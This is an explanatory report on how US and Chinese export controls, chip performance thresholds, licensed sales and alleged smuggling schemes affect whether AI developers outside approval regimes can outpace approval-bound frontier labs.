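# Export controls and compute governance as limits on unconstrained AI competitors

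## Why computing power can limit who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and a few companies build them by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If a regulator, an outside auditor and perhaps a foreign government must all agree before one of these companies starts a large training run or releases the finished model, a rival that needs nobody's agreement can keep working during the wait and may overtake it. A common answer to this problem is that governments can restrict who gets computing power, or compute, because the chips are scarce and only a handful of firms make them. Export controls do this by law, requiring a licence before a seller may send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. Compute governance is the wider term for using control over chips and data centres to monitor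 or limit AI development.

A developer is approval-bound if it needs approval from one or more outside parties before taking certain steps in training or release. An unconstrained competitor can take the same steps without that approval, whatever country it works in.

How much of its lead a developer loses while waiting for approval depends on when the approval is required. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a six-month lead over an unconstrained competitor and approval takes two months. If approval is required only at release, and the developer trains its next model while it waits, the lead shrinks to four months and stays there. If approval is required before every training run, and the staff and chips can do little else during the wait, the developer loses two months with each generation and has no lead after three generations. Limits on chips can offset these delays by lengthening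 the lead or removing the competitor.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe what a strict approval scheme might look like. Chipmakers would modify AI chips to start a job only once every party had signed it cryptographically, which would give each party a veto over large training runs. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, which need several authorised people to open them. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative, and worry that each veto-holder would gain enormous power and would need sensitive details of a run to judge it. In a footnote, they add that companies elsewhere would not necessarily match a pause by one company, or even by every company in the Global North, and they see reason to doubt that a rule binding rival blocs is feasible.

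That lock remains a proposal, but one American developer has already had to suspend models because of an outside party. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which puts the stoppage at 18 days. The letter applied to Anthropic but not to its American competitors, and it used an export control, the same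 kind of law that is supposed to hold foreign rivals back.

### Who might be unconstrained

Chinese companies are the obvious candidates for unconstrained competitors, since no American or European approval scheme has authority over what they train at home. But American companies could also be unconstrained if their own government's scheme is voluntary in practice and they decline to take part. In July 2026 the US government was close to a final framework for evaluating advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described it as voluntary, with open questions about which models count as frontier models and whether companies could really decline.

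A government that trains its own models could also be an unconstrained competitor, because it can exempt itself from its own rules. However, few governments could train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, and that staying at the frontier becomes between 2 and 3.5 times as expensive every year. They conclude that building a national AI capability is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states.

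Chinese developers do need their own state's permission to offer some AI services to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public inside China. Article 17, in the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that providers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the preceding two months. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that call an already filed model.

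The assessment mainly covers how a service handles content. An article in Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that Beijing could extend the assessment to dangerous capabilities by adding new standards, without a new legal theory. It adds that the present requirements are intrusive but public, so companies can plan around them. The Interim Measures exclude research and development, as well as business applications that do not serve the public, and these exclusions matter most for the approval problem. Under these rules, a Chinese developer needs approval to launch a chatbot at home but not to train the underlying model.

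In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposal covers deploying restricted models on servers abroad but not internet access to models that stay on Chinese servers. Days later, an account with ties to state media said that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

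Both companies have also set limits of their own. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that MiniMax kept some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and that DeepSeek announced stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. These limits are voluntary, and a company can drop them as soon as they become expensive, so they do not make either company approval-bound.

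### What training and running a model require

Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and its size is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They take Nvidia's H100 chip at a peak of 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a real run achieves 30 per cent of that. The run then needs

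2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 19 million chip-hours. At the rental price they assume, $5.60 an hour, the bill is roughly $105 million. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish in 39 days. A cluster of 2,000 would take about 13 months.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes perhaps a few dozen chips per copy. Serving millions of users takes many copies, so most AI compute goes into running models rather than training them. Amazon's cloud business has put inference at 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload, and Google has put it at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021.

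Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute stands out because adding more of it has so reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow together. Developers have acted on these laws by using much more compute. The amount used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips. A developer that can upgrade its chips but cannot add more will fall behind that trend unless it finds efficiency gains elsewhere.

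### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. They also rate the other ingredients of AI on these properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
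| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Chips are detectable because frontier training needs so many of them in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a grid connection. But a determined state could put a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show whether the machines inside a building are training a model or serving web pages.

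Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While a chip is running one actor's work, it is also unavailable to others. Algorithms have neither property, since anyone can copy a published method with almost no effort. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Unlike the talent of a research team, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and interconnect. A law can therefore set a threshold for the performance of a chip or for the FLOP used in a training run.

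Few industries have a supply chain this concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and in 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the finer grades of chip. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Its share of all AI chips is lower than that today, because Google designs its own, the TPU. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI chips* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. But Google is also American, so its entry does little to weaken the US government's control over the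 supply of chips.

A few companies also own most of the finished chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use. A government can therefore restrict developers that rent compute, including foreign ones, through the companies that supply it.

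The power to exclude others from using a chip belongs to whoever physically holds it, and much of the dispute over chip controls comes back to this problem with the argument from excludability. A government that licenses an export does not hold the chip, so after the sale it depends on the buyer's honesty or on its own inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the abilities that US export controls assume officials have: verifying who uses a chip and for what, detecting its diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted parties from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The four properties therefore show that control over chips is possible, but whether a particular government has that control is an empirical question.

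### Three things a limit on chips could do

People who say chip controls "work" may mean that the controls prevent an actor from building frontier AI, slow its progress, or limit how widely it can run a model it already has. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others.

Keeping an actor from reaching a given capability means holding its compute below what that capability requires, and the requirement keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this process with actors of different budgets. Rising efficiency first lets the largest investor reach a capability, and later lets an actor with a moderate budget reach it too (the "access effect"). But the same gains also give the large investor better performance for its money, so by then it has reached more advanced capabilities. A limit on chips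 could therefore keep an actor away from the frontier for as long as extra compute still improves performance, but it probably could not keep that actor from any fixed capability permanently. Relative position matters to someone who fears losing a race, but the danger of a model that can help design a pathogen depends on a fixed level of capability, which a limit on chips can only delay.

The more modest claim is that chip limits delay a developer. A restricted developer may assemble its chips more slowly, settle for worse ones, or spend its engineers' time adapting to them. Chinese developers gave a similar account to visitors at a 2026 AI conference. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", with extra engineering time as part of the burden. The 13 months in the example above are roughly an upper bound, since a developer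 with a tenth of the chips would train a smaller model or look for a method that needs less computing power rather than wait. The important measure is the lag, the number of months by which a developer's best model trails the first model of equal capability. A lag helps with the approval problem only if it outlasts the approvals, and chip limits may cause only part of it.

Limits on computing power can also constrain a developer after training. A developer that has a strong model, even one it copied or stole, still needs chips to serve it to many people or to run many copies at once. With too few, it has to ration access, raise prices or offer a weaker version. An approval-bound developer therefore loses less by waiting, because a competitor that releases a model first but can serve only a small market takes fewer of its customers. A chip shortage does much less to prevent misuse, because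 a few dozen chips will run a copy and some dangerous tasks may need only a handful of queries.

Peak chip speed is a poor measure of how many AI agents, systems that work through long tasks with software tools, a developer can run. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Running agents also depends considerably on memory and the links between chips, so two developers with the same number of operations per second may be able to run very different numbers of agents.

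## How the chip export rules work and how they have changed

A chip's peak arithmetic speed largely determines whether it needs an American export licence, though speed is a crude measure of what a developer can do with the chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, first limited the speed of AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limit a year later. Nvidia responded each time with a chip just within the limit. Since late 2025 the US government has also been willing to license some chips far above the limit, but the Chinese government has kept most of those out of mainland China.

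### How a chip comes under control

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes the results comparable. According to BIS's technical note, which the logistics company Gomsa (2026) reprints, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length.

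A designer could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones and wiring them together. Since October 2023, BIS has therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
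|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let exporters ship lower-tier chips without a licence if they first notified BIS and it did not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming and workstation cards, come under these limits only at a TPP of 4,800 or more.

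The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the upper limit. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.5, also over the limit for that measure.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold, because Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100. A chip with the same speed on less than 740 square millimetres of silicon would have come under control.

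TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from the United States would miss most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also requires licences for shipments to companies headquartered in China, even when their data centres are elsewhere. For shipments to China itself, BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

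### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. Nvidia quickly got around the rule by slowing the links without reducing arithmetic performance. It sold a version of the A100, its leading chip of 2020, as the A800, with links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H100 became the H800, with links cut from 900 to 400.

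Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but engineers can work around part of the loss. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the two chips as "barely downgraded" and attributes this to poorly designed controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link test in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. By then, the gap in the limits had given buyers a year to stock up on AI chips, twice as long as the six-month delay BIS had rejected for the 2022 rule. BIS explained that Chinese buyers could have used that delay to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts.

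Nvidia next responded with the H20. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 very high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. That rate often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. ChinaTalk puts the H20's arithmetic performance at about 15 per cent of that of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip of the same generation, but judges the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. The 2023 limits therefore restricted the training of models much more than their use.

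ChinaTalk adds up China's legal purchases using sales estimates from Epoch AI. The last column converts each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
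| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is more confident in this estimate than in those for the rest of China's supply, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About 86 per cent of the total is chips that Nvidia and AMD adapted to the controls and sold after they began. The total understates what buyers gained, because each H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100 even for the work the H20 does well.

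These purchases had effects long after BIS closed the gap, because chips already bought keep working for years after a new limit stops further sales. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s. In mid-2025, MiniMax reported using H800s for the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model, and Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on them. These were among the strongest Chinese models of their time, and they appeared 14 to 21 months after BIS barred further sales of the chip.

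### The H20 reversal and the AI Diffusion Rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The published TPP limits did not change. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, so it addressed the gap in the rules that had made the H20 attractive.

The US government reversed course within months. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

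Nvidia also kept designing weaker products. According to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), Chinese companies showed little interest in the cut-down RTX 6000D card in 2025 because they hoped Washington would allow something better. By October 2026 that hope had faded, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards priced at about $11,400 each, mainly to run trained models.

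Nvidia may deliver only a small share of those cards. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) cites one person who said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. For the three companies, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Nvidia's production capacity limits these orders more than the export rules do.

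The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule in January of that year. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, whereas earlier rules had concentrated on China and on countries that might pass chips to it. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries received a quota, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained barred. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and approved data-centre companies could exceed it. The rule would also have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

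A global quota, which Nvidia strongly opposed, would have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent large clusters in third countries. It would also have given the US government a say in who could build frontier-scale data centres in most of the world, including countries with no approval scheme of their own.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it. The department did not formally rescind it until 16 November 2026, in a new rule aimed mainly at overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

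### Licensed sales of the H200

According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. This was a much larger concession than allowing the H20. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is over three times the upper limit and almost seven times that of the H20.

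The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS kept the same limits but changed how it reviews applications. It now considers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, provided that the exporter certifies that the sale meets several conditions. The sale must not cause delays for American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers.

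That last condition does not cap China's total compute, because it applies to each product separately and the allowance grows as American sales grow.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to go there before they go to China. The US government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States.

Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were slow. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described them as negligible in July. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). To protect domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted the companies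 to keep the rest outside the mainland, and regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting approval. By then, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, so known deliveries to the mainland were in the tens of thousands. Small additional quantities had entered through intermediaries. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the stockpile has more computing power than all the legal purchases in the table above.

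The figure comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia's reported sales give reason to doubt it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even at $11,400 each, the price of the much weaker workstation card, that is only about 210,000 chips, and deliveries had been negligible as late as July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded many of the stored chips as sales to China, or they came through other channels, or the estimate is too high.

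Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced this on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

For most of 2026, Beijing limited the supply of H200s more tightly than Washington did. This slows Chinese developers as an American ban would, but an American developer waiting for approval cannot rely on it. Beijing could release the stored chips whenever it decided that faster model training mattered more than protecting its chipmakers.

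### The argument over selling older chips

Supporters of licensed sales argue that China will get computing power anyway, and that the United States is better off if American companies supply it. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia chips have a reason to keep buying them. Each sale also takes an order away from a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei, which needs revenue and demanding customers to improve. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a BIS press release. Trump's own reasons were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

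The worry about substitutes has precedent. William Reinsch, a former head of American export administration, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives in night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, and cost American companies revenue that would have paid for their next products. Nvidia's experience in China partly fits this account. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the restrictions had cut its share of the Chinese data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, BNN Bloomberg reported. But Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's products, and ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s in 2026.

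Opponents reply that the chips help Chinese developers immediately, while any benefit from making them dependent on American technology is uncertain and years away. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said of the H200 decision, "We are literally handing away our advantage." If all ten approved buyers had the 100,000-chip ceiling reported for ByteDance and Tencent, they could have bought a million H200s, with more than twice the computing power of all earlier legal purchases. Reinsch is sceptical of both camps, but he accepts that leaks matter more now that the United States has a close competitor.

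The case for selling chips also depends on how quickly AI is advancing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended licensed sales by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, so a few years' head start would bring no decisive advantage. Progress since February has made that premise outdated. The article accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it, so by its own reasoning the case for selling is now weaker.

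Beijing's response is a more direct problem for the argument from dependence. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but the officials wanted Chinese processors to have priority for running models. Under that policy, companies use American chips where Chinese alternatives are weakest, and domestic chipmakers keep the larger market for inference. The United States would be helping to train rival models without slowing Chinese substitution much. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

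If Beijing allowed imports freely, chip sales might still slow Chinese chipmaking, but they would also give Chinese developers far more chips for training. Someone who mainly wants to protect American revenue could reasonably accept that trade-off. It looks bad for an approval-bound developer, because the sales could shorten its lead within a year or two, while a weaker Chinese chip industry would help it only later, if at all.

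## Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers have also obtained large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips without an American licence. Most known smuggling is diversion, in which a company that may lawfully receive the chips buys them and someone then redirects them to China. Estimates of the total through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 460,000 for all of China's legal purchases. If the true total is near the top of that range, smugglers supplied more than half of China's AI compute, and the licence rules held unconstrained competitors back much less than they appear to.

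### The alleged Supermicro scheme

The most detailed public account of diversion comes from an American criminal case. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing controlled chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the server manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The account below consists of allegations not yet proven at trial.

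According to the prosecutors, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false documents that presented Company-1 as the final user, so that the manufacturer would approve the sale.
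3. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1.
4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give less detail about the other $2 billion, but allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

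Both the manufacturer and the US government inspected Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies, while surveillance cameras recorded them. An inspector who only counts machines and reads their labels could easily miss the substitution.

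### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the original charges in the same case. It adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and connects the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, hid the real buyers behind companies that Shao controlled, and coordinated shipments to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

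Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Liaw is awaiting trial and that Chang and Shao are fugitives. Megaspeed is not among the three defendants. But according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, the case appears to be the first in which American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling.

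Reporters had raised suspicions a year earlier. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or in transit, so the difference does not show that any went to China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had broken export rules, and that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both statements came before the new charges. Passing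 an inspection is less reassuring because dummy servers were allegedly used elsewhere in the case, so the law firm's count will be convincing only if the firm tests the chips themselves.

Nvidia has said that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, but it also put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Bloomberg traced another $787 million of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company has trouble controlling diversion because the leak probably involves its "customer's customer's customer".

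### Estimating the total

Prosecutors and journalists find only some of the smuggled chips, so any estimate of the total depends on a guess about the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) addresses this problem by examining both chips leaving lawful supply chains and chips on sale inside China.

The diversion count starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up almost 90 per cent of the total. A case involving a company called Hao Global is backed by a plea deal but covers only 1,776 chips.

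Epoch AI then reduces the count, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It also treats reports in general as about 80 per cent accurate.

Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling. Its median detection rate is about 25 per cent, which implies a true total about four times what investigators found. It chose this rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the rate is 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is 33 per cent. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, although a note gives 10 to 60. The resulting diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

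The resale count multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. A few very large dealers could push it much higher. For 2024 and 2025 together, the simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

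A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 at 25 per cent detection implies that investigators have found about 130,000 H100-equivalents that really reached China. The table holds that number fixed and varies the rate. The last column gives the simple average of each result and the resale median of 700,000.

| Share of diversion detected | Diversion estimate | Average with resale estimate |
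|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 | 615,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 | 480,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 | 430,000 |

Epoch AI averages the two sides across many simulated draws, giving somewhat more weight to diversion. Its combined median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

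Averaging makes this range narrower than the range for either side, but the two counts are not fully independent. Five of the alleged cases appear in both lists, and both counts draw on the same newspaper investigations. A single detection rate may also be too simple, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers is probably easier to notice than a dealer selling a few dozen chips a month. If so, investigators may already have found most of the large schemes, and multiplying them by four would overstate the total.

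In the December indictment, prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro helped supply Megaspeed. Epoch AI had treated the two as separate cases with different suppliers, so its diversion estimate may count some chips twice. Removing Megaspeed altogether would lower the estimate by about 30 per cent. But the charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, a possibility that Epoch discounted heavily.

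### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the number for 2024 alone. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable. ChinaTalk made its estimate by projecting the CNAS figure for 2024 forward to 2025.

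| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | uses CNAS | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It counts about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100. The broad agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch took its resale method from CNAS.

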